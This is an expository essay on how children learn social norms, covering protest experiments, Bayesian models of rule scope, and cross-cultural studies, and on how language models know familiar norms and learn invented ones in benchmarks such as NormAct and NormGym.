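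Some protest may be meant as help. Brandl and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turkish toddlers watched a puppet try to play correctly but fail because its hands were tied. The children offered more help than when the puppet simply played wrongly, but they used just as much normative language. "You have to do it like this" can be advice to someone who is struggling. Other protest may be a complaint about foolishness, like that of the baseball fans who criticize a badly placed fielder. In a 2012 experiment by Ben Kenward, preschoolers objected more when a puppet tried to polish jewels with a black marker than when it broke a convention for sorting them.

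The remaining explanation, surprise, is the hardest to exclude. A child who has learned that people push the block may be annoyed when someone tips the board, and may have learned to say "that's wrong" when annoyed. Children tell Max what to do instead of just staring or revising their expectations, which counts against this explanation, although no single remark is conclusive.

The answer also depends on what counts as a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people follow a social norm partly because they believe that others expect them to. By that standard, a child must have a view about what people expect of one another, which none of these experiments tested. On a less demanding view, the child only has to treat one way of acting as correct in a given setting and expect others to comply. Three-year-olds' protests are good evidence that they do this, because each rival explanation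 fails in at least some of the experiments. The protests are weaker evidence that the children regard the standard as belonging to a group.

### What infants expect

If protest requires speech and confidence, infants might understand norms before they can show it. In *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, Köster and Hepach (2024) showed 11-month-olds animations in which two characters performed the same action, such as knocking two balls together. A third character then did the same or something different, and the first two either welcomed it happily or growled and turned away.

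The researchers could measure the pupils of 29 infants. These infants' pupils were wider, a sign of surprise, when the pair rejected a character that had acted as they did or welcomed one that had not. This pattern can't be a reaction to angry faces or new actions alone, because each appeared equally often in expected and unexpected endings. But the infants did not look longer at the unexpected endings. The researchers also lengthened the baseline for each pupil measurement from the planned half second to two seconds to keep more of the data. The result (p = 0.019) is therefore suggestive and needs repeating.

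If the finding is sound, the infants expected characters to welcome those who act as they do and reject those who don't. That is an expectation about what others *will* do. Someone can predict that the host will frown at a guest who doesn't tap without thinking that the guest did anything wrong. Köster and Hepach raise this possibility, but favor the interpretation that infants grasp norms implicitly before they start to protest violations. They also consider that the infants may have seen only liking and disliking in the characters' reactions.

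Schmidt and Rakoczy's argument that looking cannot separate "will" from "ought" also applies to pupil dilation. The experiment gets closer to norms than most infant studies because it includes sanctions, and a child who expects sanctions has a useful clue to what the rules are. But to distinguish "will" from "ought", researchers need to see infants do something about a breach, which a better eye-tracker or a larger sample would not show.

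The earliest signs that children treat an action as a rule appear at around 18 months. In a 2019 study, toddlers of that age corrected a partner who changed their shared activity, but they were taking part in it, so they may only have wanted it to continue. Two-year-olds correct a puppet in a game, mostly with commands, and three-year-olds say what it must do, though some of this progress may be in vocabulary.

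Brandl and colleagues suggest looking for evidence other than protest that a child understands a rule. They imagine a child whose bedtime is eight o'clock and who looks at the clock when her mother comes in early to turn off the light. Checking whether the rule applies yet is a sign that she understands it, and she can check before she complains.

### Enforcement in other societies

The studies of protest described so far tested mostly German children. In 2022, Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues reported an experiment with 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. The children learned a sorting game, then watched another child play it. Across the societies, they stepped in more often when the other child appeared to break the rules than when the child followed them. How often they stepped in, and whether they used words, gestures or actions, varied between societies. These children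 were older than those in the puppet studies, so the experiment doesn't show that three-year-olds everywhere would protest after seeing one action.

Children in different communities also learn norms in different ways. For *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) asked 66 adults how they had learned to share. The adults lived in two villages in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers live alongside Bandongo fisher-farmers. For sharing within their own group, 63% of the Bandongo mentioned instruction first, compared with 13% of the BaYaka. Among the BaYaka, 77% said they had learned by watching and imitating.

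Adults may forget the less obvious ways they were taught. None of the BaYaka mentioned being sent to deliver plates of food to other households, although the researchers had often seen children do this. Still, the answers suggest that in some societies explicit teaching is not the main way children learn norms. Lew-Levy and colleagues think the Bandongo may rely more on explicit teaching because their sharing depends on status, kinship and debts, which are harder to work out by watching.

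The study is less informative about when children learn these norms. In a game, 179 children and adults chose between keeping two sweets and giving one away. The researchers conclude that children acquire norms for sharing within and between the two groups by middle childhood. But the estimated rate of sharing was 42% at the youngest ages and between 36% and 45% in adults, so there was hardly any change whose timing could be estimated. The estimated ages at which children reach the adult pattern range from about 11 to 13, with margins of error of six years or more either way. The researchers doubt that choices in such a game reflect how people share in daily life.

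BaYaka adults do not usually single out someone who fails to share. They may blame a poor hunt on improper sharing, condemn selfishness in general terms in a public speech, or act it out in a satirical performance. In a study of protest, a BaYaka child who said nothing to a misbehaving puppet might therefore know the norm but be following a second norm about how to respond when somebody breaks it.

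## Whom and what a rule covers: learning from few examples

A child who corrects a puppet must have some idea of who has to follow the rule and what counts as breaking it. A few examples can't settle either question. Statistical models show how a learner could still make a good guess by noticing which kinds of example never turn up. The guesses of adults and of seven- and eight-year-olds partly match these models, whereas younger children tend to assume that a new rule applies to everyone. But designers give the models a list of possible rules to choose from, and researchers mostly don't know how children arrive at such a list.

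### What a few examples leave open

Suppose the visitor is at a family party and has heard the host rebuke three people for walking in without tapping the doorframe. There is clearly a rule, but the visitor doesn't know whether it covers guests as well as family. The rule might forbid only walking in without tapping, or it might also require people to stop anyone who forgets. The visitor also doesn't know whether someone who enters by accident, or whose arms are full, has broken it.

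Explicit teaching seldom fills these gaps. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, point out that outside the law, people rarely state the full scope of a rule. Parents' moral instructions to young children are mostly of the form "no!" or "don't!". Children also often work out whom a rule covers without hearing who is exempt.

### The size principle

The size principle is the rule of Bayesian learning by which examples favor the narrowest hypothesis that fits them, more strongly with each example. It follows from counting. Say there are twenty people at the party, ten of them family, and all three people the host rebuked were family members. If the rule covers only the family, and each of them is equally likely to be the next person rebuked, the probability of any particular person being next is 1 in 10. If the rule covers everyone, it is 1 in 20.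 For n independent examples, these probabilities multiply:

P(examples | rule) = (1 ÷ number of people the rule covers)ⁿ

Three rebukes therefore have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the narrow rule and 1 in 8,000 under the wide one, which favors the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If the visitor began by thinking that a rule for everyone was four times as likely as a rule for the family, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives 2 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule. After one rebuke, the odds would still have favored the wide rule by 2 to 1, and after two they would have been even. A single rebuke to a guest would eliminate the narrow rule.

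*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates the same reasoning with dice. Someone picks a die with six to ten sides and rolls it twelve times, getting only numbers below six. Any of the dice could produce those rolls, but the six-sided die is about 459 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one.

The calculation assumes that the examples are a random sample of the cases the rule covers. If the host is too polite to correct guests, the visitor will hear only family members being rebuked, whichever rule is in force. The three rebukes then leave the odds at 1 to 4. The same is true if the guests all arrived before the visitor started paying attention. A learner therefore has to consider how the examples came about as well as what they have in common.

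### Acts and outcomes

Many rules forbid people to do something but don't require them to prevent it. A rule against dropping litter, for example, doesn't usually oblige anyone to pick up other people's litter. Some theorists think that people are born expecting rules to work this way. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), the philosopher Shaun Nichols and four colleagues argue that the size principle, which favors the narrowest hypothesis that fits the examples, can explain this expectation. The bad outcomes a person causes are a subset of those the person causes or allows, so a rule against only causing them is the narrower hypothesis. If every breach a child hears about is something a person did rather than allowed, the child should favor the narrower rule.

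*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post, describes experiments on how people learn new rules from examples of violations. According to the post, people who had seen only examples of harmful actions applied the rule to other harmful actions, but not to failures to prevent the same harm. They applied it to such failures only if the examples had included some.

One example was enough to produce the narrow reading. This is a little hard to explain with the size principle, because the preference it predicts for the narrow rule grows with each example. After one example, the principle favors the narrow rule only by the ratio of the number of cases each rule covers, so either the wide rule must cover far more cases or people must already expect rules to be about actions.

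Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, accept that people have this expectation and suggest that they learn it from other rules. They call it an overhypothesis, a general belief about what rules are like. In one experiment, participants first learned either three rules against causing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. Those who had learned rules against allowing outcomes were more likely to interpret a new rule in the same way. In another experiment, three such rules had a stronger effect than one.

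These results show that experience can change the expectation, which makes it plausible that experience also created it. They don't rule out an inborn tendency that experience later modifies. The account also has to explain the many wider rules that people learn. May lists ordinary wrongs that consist in not doing something, such as not paying a debt, not answering an email or forgetting a birthday. Nichols answers that people learn a wide rule when they meet examples that a narrow one can't cover.

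### One group or everyone

Many rules bind or protect only some people. Only cashiers may take money from the till, and the anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. A common explanation for narrow rules is a tribal bias, which leads people to assume that whatever a group does is a rule for that group alone. Partington and colleagues tested whether people could instead infer such rules from evidence.

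In one study, 480 adults saw an island with about a hundred inhabitants. In most conditions, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about a third of each group wore a ribbon. The participants then watched a video that picked out four ribbon wearers from the same group and described each as breaking a rule. The rule breakers' group made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the population. The participants judged whether wearing a ribbon was also against the rule for another member of that group, for a member of the other group and for a visitor to the island.

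Both groups wore ribbons equally often in every condition, so a bias that depends only on the presence of groups would have the same effect in each. The size principle predicts that people will favor a narrow rule more when all the breaches come from a small minority. Adults extended the rule to the other group 28% of the time when the breaches came from a 20% minority, 39% when they came from half the population, and 48% when they came from an 80% majority.

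The researchers then gave the 20% and 80% versions to 120 children aged five to eight. The table shows how often participants applied the rule only to the group whose members had broken it. It leaves out answers that fit none of the expected patterns, including those of children who didn't apply the rule even to that group.

| | Breaches from a 20% minority | Breaches from an 80% majority |
|---|---|---|
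| Adults | 119 of 222 trials (54%) | 93 of 217 (43%) |
| Children aged 7 and 8 | 17 of 51 (33%) | 8 of 45 (18%) |
| Children aged 5 and 6 | 4 of 47 (9%) | 7 of 45 (16%) |

The older children adjusted to the size of the group, as adults did. The younger ones mostly applied the rule to everybody in both conditions. When the researchers asked the children to state the rule in their own words, even the younger ones who gave a clear answer showed some sensitivity to group size.

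The younger children probably don't have difficulty with statistics in general, since three- and four-year-olds who see someone pick only blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles infer that the person prefers blue flowers. Children may expect rules, unlike preferences, to be shared. They may also have needed a better reason to think that the two groups lived differently, since they knew only the groups' names and appearance.

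A learner who began with even odds would almost never have extended the rule to the other group in the 20% condition, and would have extended it 29% of the time in the 80% condition. Both adults and children extended it much more often than that. Partington and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards inclusive rules, which is the opposite of a tribal bias.

But no single prior explains the adults' answers. If these answers reflect probabilities, the adults must have started with odds of about 240 to 1 in favor of an inclusive rule in the 20% condition, 10 to 1 in the 50% condition and 2 to 1 in the 80% condition. The size principle correctly predicts the direction of the effect but greatly overestimates its strength. Perhaps some participants ignored the groups or didn't treat four examples chosen by an experimenter as a random sample.

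Children treat some rules as applying only to some people. In a 2012 study, Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello found that children's enforcement depended on the rule-breaker's group. Partington and colleagues take this study to suggest that children apply moral norms to everyone but conventions only within a group. This would make sense for guests from another family, who may greet people in their own way but may not hit anyone.

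### Norms as constraints that people share

In these experiments, somebody tells the learner that a rule exists and points out when people break it. Often, though, a learner can only observe people's behavior. Inverse planning needs a further hypothesis to infer a rule from behavior alone. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, add one by assuming that a desire belongs to one person, whereas a norm influences everyone in the setting. An observer can therefore combine evidence from several people to infer a norm.

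Their model has two people, an actor and an onlooker. N stands for whether the norm exists, A₁ for whether the actor complies and A₂ for whether the onlooker objects to a breach. D₁ and D₂ stand for what each of them wants. In the version they prefer, norms affect both what people want and what they do:

P(N | A₁, A₂) ∝ P(N) × [sum over D₁ of P(D₁ | N) × P(A₁ | D₁, N)] × [sum over D₂ of P(D₂ | N) × P(A₂ | D₂, N)]

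Each bracket gives the probability of one person's behavior, averaged over what that person might want. Suppose a visitor thinks there is an even chance that the house has a tapping rule, and then sees the host's daughter walk in without tapping. If people skip the tap 20% of the time when there is a rule and 90% of the time when there isn't, the probability of a rule falls to 18%. Her father then tells her off. If this would happen half the time under a rule and 2% of the time without one, the probability rises to 85%, so seeing someone break a rule and be told off for it can be good evidence that the rule exists.

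Two hundred American adults judged similar scenes, in which a diner left a tray on the table or a pedestrian dropped some paper. Some participants supplied the probabilities for the formula, and others made the judgments it was supposed to predict. The second group thought a norm was less likely to exist after someone broke it, and more likely again if an onlooker objected. The preferred model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.94 for the tray and 0.93 for the litter.

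These figures are weaker evidence for including norms in the model than they appear. A version with desires but no norms also reached 0.94 for the tray, though only 0.77 for the litter. Many participants were sure the norms existed before anybody had acted, so the experiment shows little about how people learn unfamiliar norms.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn several norms at once. The agents live in a Markov game, a simulated world in which everyone acts at each step, their actions together change the world, and each collects its own rewards. They earn rewards by eating apples, which grow back more slowly if nobody cleans the river. A possible norm is a yes-or-no test of an agent's behavior, where v equals 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. Agents count the expected cost of breaches against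 their rewards:

adjusted reward = own reward − sum over possible norms of [P(norm) × cost of a breach × v]

A newcomer learns by asking how well each norm would explain what the others do:

P(norm | action) ∝ P(norm) × P(action | situation, norm)

The last term comes from the same kind of formula as in goal inference. Walking past apples on a neighbor's land is odd for an agent that only wants apples, but makes sense if there is a rule against taking them. The newcomer also assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, so it doesn't have to work out what each of them believes.

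In the main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms. There were 68 candidate norms, including a ban on taking apples from foreign territory and a duty to pay the cleaner. Within 300 steps, the newcomer had learned 83% of the norms in force, whereas methods that learn by trial and error, without planning, need millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it was confident about were in force. Some of the others overlapped with norms in force, and some described situations that the agents avoided for other reasons. The newcomer also tended to miss the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, often failed, and so appeared to have no such duty.

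The newcomer infers too many rules, somewhat like the three-year-olds who infer a norm from one deliberate action. The resemblance is limited because the model's norms are close to descriptive expectations. By the paper's definition, an agent that believes in a norm expects everyone to comply with it at some minimum rate. No agent rebukes another, and agents comply because their designers made them dislike breaches. In Tan and Ong's model, an onlooker's objection gives the observer better evidence of an "ought".

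### Accidents, failed attempts and forced breaches

A rule also covers states of mind. In the 1930s, Piaget found that young children thought it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a small one on purpose. Older children thought the reverse. He concluded that children first judge by outcomes and later judge by intentions instead.

Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, propose a less complete change. They told 293 children aged four to eight about accidents and failed attempts. For example, one boy threw a ball towards its box and broke a mirror, and another threw a ball at the mirror, but it landed in the box. The researchers asked whether each boy was naughty and whether he should be punished.

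On the first question each child answered, 34% of those asked about naughtiness called the character who had caused harm by accident naughty, but 53% of those asked about punishment said he should be punished. For a character who tried to cause harm and failed, the figures were 77% and 56%. Four-year-olds did not treat the two questions differently, but the difference appeared at five and tended to widen with age. Adults similarly rely more on intentions when judging whether an act was wrong and more on outcomes when deciding on a punishment.

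Cushman and colleagues conclude that children first learn to excuse accidents when they judge naughtiness, and that this later makes them more lenient about punishment. Better understanding of other minds wouldn't explain this order, because both questions require it equally. The researchers tested each child only once, though, so they inferred the order by comparing children of different ages. Four-year-olds also often misunderstood the stories, so the researchers excluded 28% of their responses. Those who did understand still took some account of intentions.

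Children need to understand what a person knew before they can excuse certain accidents. Melanie Killen and colleagues (2011) told children about a child who, while tidying up, threw away a bag without knowing that it contained a classmate's cupcake. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* reports that three- to five-year-olds who understood that people can hold false beliefs were more likely to think this child meant no harm, and less likely to accept punishing the child. But *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* cautions that tests of false belief also demand memory and self-control, so the link may not be due entirely to understanding minds.

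A child who condemns an accident may think the person was careless. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* examines negligence as one reason why young children seem to focus on outcomes, along with how noticeable the intention is in a story. If negligence is the reason, a child who blames the boy with the ball may be following a sensible rule against throwing balls near mirrors.

In an experiment by Josephs and colleagues (2016), children protested less about a puppet's breach of a moral norm or a convention when the puppet had not chosen it freely. Constraints therefore affect children's objections in much the same way that they are thought to affect rational imitation.

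Some rules cover accidents as well as intentional acts. Under strict liability laws, for example, someone can be guilty without having intended any harm. In a third experiment by Ayars and Nichols, participants who had read examples of such laws were more likely to think that a new rule also covered accidents. Learners may therefore learn whether intention matters under a rule partly from other rules, just as they learn whether it covers omissions.

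### Moral rules, conventions and what most people do

The psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed that children distinguish moral rules from conventions early on. Researchers test this by asking children whether an act would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, or if it happened in a place with no rule against it. Children typically say that stealing or hitting would still be wrong but that wearing pajamas to school would be fine. Judith Smetana found in 1981 that even three-year-olds treat the two kinds of rule differently. The answers concern a rule's scope, since a convention applies only where an authority or agreement supports it.

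Nichols thinks people could learn part of this distinction by noticing who agrees with whom. May illustrates this with an Australian child who learns that July is in winter, then sees films in which it is in summer. The child can conclude that each is true in its own part of the world. *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) reports experiments in which people used consensus to judge whether a claim was true everywhere.

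Consensus can't be the whole explanation, because everyone a young child knows may agree about pajamas as well as about hitting. The child might instead notice that hitting hurts. Sorting rules by consensus also divides them slightly differently than Turiel does. Many people treat the rule against marrying a cousin as a matter of local standards, although it looks more like a moral rule than a dress code.

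Children can also make the opposite mistake and treat a mere habit as a rule. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho (2017) introduced children aged 4 to 13 and adults to two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, who did harmless things differently, such as eating different berries. Children disapproved of a Hibble who ate the Glerks' kind of berry, although nobody had mentioned a rule. This disapproval declined with age. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports the same tendency in mainland China.

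Inferring "all should" from "most do" is sometimes reasonable. People mostly follow norms, so a regular pattern in a group is some evidence of a norm. Children's judgments also depend on how adults describe the pattern. According to *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, a University of Michigan news article about this research, children disapproved less when the experimenters introduced the characters as individuals ("this one") rather than as Hibbles.

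However, children do the same with animals. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, children aged four to nine said it was wrong for members of an unfamiliar animal species to behave atypically. Animals have no conventions to break, so at least some of the disapproval must come from how children think about categories. Tworek and Cimpian propose that people too readily explain patterns by the nature of the things involved. Someone who thinks people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful will easily conclude that roses are the right gift.

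These children judged differently from those in the ribbon study, who applied one group's rule to everyone, but they also had different evidence. In the berry study, children learned that each group had its own way of eating, which counts against a single rule for both, while in the ribbon study both groups dressed alike. Partington and colleagues pooled earlier studies covering 1,369 children and found that the children's judgments were broadly sensitive to the evidence they had received.

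### Where the candidate rules come from

Bayesian models explain how a learner might choose among possible rules, but not how the learner comes up with them. Partington and colleagues' model includes only two rules, one that applies to a single group and one that applies to everyone. Oldenburg and Tan generated their 68 candidate rules by combining conditions and thresholds they chose in advance. Nichols acknowledges that his account takes concepts such as agent, intention and cause for granted.

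The size principle gives absurd results if every possible rule is a candidate. The visitor at the party could consider a rule that covers only the three people the host has rebuked so far. This rule fits the evidence, and because it covers three people instead of ten, the three rebukes favor it over the family rule by 37 to 1. Nobody takes such a rule seriously, but the formula doesn't exclude it, so the learner must either not think of it or give it a very low prior. Overhypotheses can supply some of these priors, but a child can learn that most rules are about actions only if the child can already tell actions from omissions.

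Names for groups may suggest some candidates, since a child who hears of Hibbles and Glerks can easily guess that a rule covers one group and not the other. A rule's purpose may suggest others. *Learning social rules* objects that learning a rule from examples is not the same as understanding its purpose, and that people who understand the purpose can extend the rule to new cases or notice that it is badly drawn. Levine et al. (2024) propose that people decide whether someone may break a rule by imagining what everyone involved would agree to. A visitor who sees smoke coming from the kitchen can run in without tapping, even if they have never seen anyone else do so.

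Reasoning about purposes works best for rules that have an obvious point. A visitor can guess that a rule about shutting the gate covers guests, because a dog can get out no matter who leaves the gate open. To find out whether an arbitrary norm, such as the one about the tap, covers guests, the visitor has to rely on examples, on what rules are usually like, and on how the family reacts.

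## Language models: knowing familiar norms and learning unfamiliar ones

Knowing familiar norms and learning unfamiliar ones are separate abilities, and current language models are much better at knowing familiar norms. Their training text covers far more etiquette than any child hears about. A model can learn from it that guests usually greet their host, but it can't learn that one particular household taps the doorframe, because nobody has written about that household. In a 2025 study, four models predicted how appropriate Americans find everyday behavior, and their estimates were closer to the average rating than almost any participant's own ratings were. In a 2026 test with invented rules, the best model learned and followed the rule in only about half of its attempts.

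### Predicting what people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested language models' knowledge of everyday norms in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had ratings from 555 American adults, each of whom had judged 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating for each scenario, and averaged its answers.

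They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average distance between an estimate and the human average in either direction. They calculated the same figure for each participant from that person's own ratings.

| Model | Mean absolute error, in points | Participants with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
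| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could answer only in whole numbers. It still favors the models, because they predicted the average while participants gave their own ratings. If people's opinions of a scenario typically differ from the average by 1.6 points, participants who gave their own opinion would typically have an error of 1.6, even if they knew the average exactly. A model that was wrong by one point would beat most of them.

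Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are estimating a shared standard, not stating a personal taste. This is probably truer of fighting in church than of chewing gum on a bus. They also suggest a better test, in which people predict the average rating, as the models did. Without that test, the study shows that models predict American norms very well, but not that they predict them better than Americans do. It also doesn't show how well models predict the norms of other countries.

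The models tended to make the same mistakes. All four rated kissing at the movies 1.5 to 3 points more acceptable than people did. They also rated mumbling at the movies 2 to 3 points too low, perhaps because mumbling is usually rude, though it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did. The researchers suspect that these models treated reading as a private distraction, while people thought of hymns and scripture.

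Across all the scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. Noise in the human averages explains only a little of this correlation, by pushing every model's error in the same direction. Asking a second model is therefore a less independent check than asking a second person from another family.

### Following familiar norms without a reminder

A phrase such as "reading in church" names the behavior to judge, but in ordinary life a person also has to notice that a norm applies. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and helping conflicts with keeping a safe distance. The model chooses the best of five actions and the best justification for it. The top model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7% of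 the time, compared with 92.4% for people. These 2025 scores are a poor guide to current models.

More recently, *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when nobody asks them about norms. It gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro ordinary tasks in 550 simulated scenes. For example, a model that had to get to the other side of a road could plan a route over the crosswalk or straight through the traffic, and both would get it there.

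The models' plans reached the goal 67.4% of the time but followed the relevant norm only 24.7% of the time. Compliance rose to 43.9% when the researchers named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and to 63.8% when they stated the rule. In the tasks about washing used dishes and returning shared objects, no model ever complied without a reminder.

This doesn't mean that the models had never learned that people wash up after themselves. An agent that receives an instruction and a list of possible actions may treat the instruction as its whole job. The models also broke the rule in over a third of trials after the researchers had stated it, so some of the failures must come from planning in this simulation. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro further kinds of help, which show more about where it went wrong:

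| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| The broad category of the norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A hint from a small model trained for this purpose | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant objects and their positions | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
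| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

General norms hardly helped, but a description of the scene that mentioned no norm helped almost as much as the rule did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model mainly has trouble finding the relevant evidence in the picture. However, the people who wrote the descriptions included what mattered for the task, so the descriptions also showed which details were relevant. Either way, Gemini 3 Pro seems to have learned many of these norms without applying them. Brandl and colleagues found something similar in children, who knew a red-light rule but mostly said nothing about it.

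### Normative competence

All of these tests use norms that a model could have learned from its training text. Normative competence is the ability to find out which norms a group enforces and to act on them. Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, break it into detecting a sanction, attributing it to the behavior that caused it, and adjusting what one does next. A visitor who walks in without tapping the doorframe has to notice that the silence in the hall is a rebuke, work out that it is for not tapping and not for, say, muddy shoes, and tap next time.

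The essay argues that AI agents will need this ability because no list of rules can be complete. An agent that runs an online shop for months will have to decide how to advertise, whom to hire and what to charge during a shortage. Nobody can foresee all of these choices, and what people tolerate will change in the meantime. The agent therefore has to predict how the people around it would judge a choice and whether they would punish it.

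Hadfield and her coauthors distinguish competence from compliance. A competent agent could predict perfectly what a group will punish and use this knowledge only to avoid getting caught. *I Know I Should* defines competence more broadly, to include both sensing what is appropriate and caring enough to do it. The narrower definition is easier to test in a machine, because researchers can instruct the machine to comply and see whether it finds out how.

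A fair test of whether a language model can learn unfamiliar norms needs rules that the model can't already know. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that the test also can't state the rules, since it would then test whether the model follows instructions.

### How NormGym works

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test with 50 arbitrary norms. It takes place in a simulated grid world, where characters move between the squares of a map of a place such as a café or a library. The language model controls a newcomer, and simple planning programs control the five to nine other characters.

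The norms belong to four families:

- Access norms (12) restrict where characters may go. For example, everyone must leave through the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when they move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
- Allocation norms (11) govern who gets what. In one, customers in orange shirts must sit at the top left, those in green at the bottom left and those in blue at the bottom right.

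A trial has two stages. In the first, the newcomer spends 200 turns in the café. It has errands to do, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and on each turn it moves one square or waits. Characters can break the norm, but when one does, a red cross visible to everyone appears beside it for one turn. The newcomer also loses 20 points each time it breaks the norm, and it earns 10 for each errand it completes. One of the other characters plans its routes without knowing the norm, so the newcomer may see someone else break it.

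On each turn, the model receives a picture of the café and a list of everyone's positions. It chooses a move, then writes down its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the model's last guess and give it new episodes with different starting positions and errands. Three of these take place in the café and three in a different building. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't comply by accident. The main score, joint success, is the share of episodes in which the newcomer completes both errands without breaking the norm.

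The model is told in its instructions that the group follows a social norm, that it should try to infer this norm, and that a red cross marks a breach. A visitor to a strange house, by contrast, has to notice that there is a rule and recognize an awkward silence as a sanction. NormGym mostly tests whether the model can work out what a sanction was for and act on it.

### How well the models learned the norms

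The table shows joint success in the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

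Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Navigation was not the main obstacle for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its errands. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well once the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures must come from not having learned the norm properly. What the models learned carried over to new buildings, where Claude Opus 5 still scored 51.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 40.7%.

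The human figure of 88% is based on only the best result for each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people attempted two norms each, from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. If each person had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of four people would succeed 87% of the time. The 88% is therefore compatible with an average well below Claude Opus 5's score, and we can't tell from the study whether people are better at this than the best model.

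Neural networks trained from scratch by trial and error, with a million steps on each norm, reached only 8% to 12.7% joint success in the café. When breaches and collisions carried no penalty, the networks completed nearly all their errands but usually broke the norm. With the penalties, they spent more than half their turns waiting, and in about a fifth of test episodes they never moved. A language model that learns half of the norms in 200 turns is fast by comparison.

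Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since these tests, but nobody appears to have published their NormGym scores.

### What the models learned from

To track the models' learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every written guess against the true norm. Thirty human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these grades. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 turns and then mostly stopped improving, although the newcomers kept breaking the norm and receiving red crosses.

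The guesses improved most after the newcomer broke a norm itself, less after it saw someone else break one, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of a character from another group. It kept this guess for 56 turns, although other characters made 173 such moves in that time without receiving a red cross. It changed the guess only when it received a red cross itself.

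Some of this difference is reasonable. A customer who sits next to the left door would probably leave through it even without a rule, so this exit is very weak evidence that a rule exists. Even a perfect learner would therefore usually revise its guess less after a single act of compliance than after a sanction. But 173 unpunished moves are overwhelming evidence against a ban on such moves.

The design of the test may also contribute. The model's memory contains its ten most recent turns, plus up to five earlier turns on which it received a sanction. It keeps no comparable record of other characters' sanctions. A red cross on another character appears in the picture for only one turn, and the model keeps no record of it unless it wrote about it in its notes. A newcomer with a better record of others' mistakes might learn more from them, and this would be easy to test.

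Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. People can be wrong about how they learned something, but the three-year-olds who corrected a puppet after watching an adult had not needed to break the rule first.

### Invented rules and irrelevant habits

The models also inferred rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5's final guess often contained four or more rules, and 43% of all the rules it listed had no basis in the true norm. In one trial, it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, then added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Oldenburg and Tan's simulated newcomer made the same kind of mistake.

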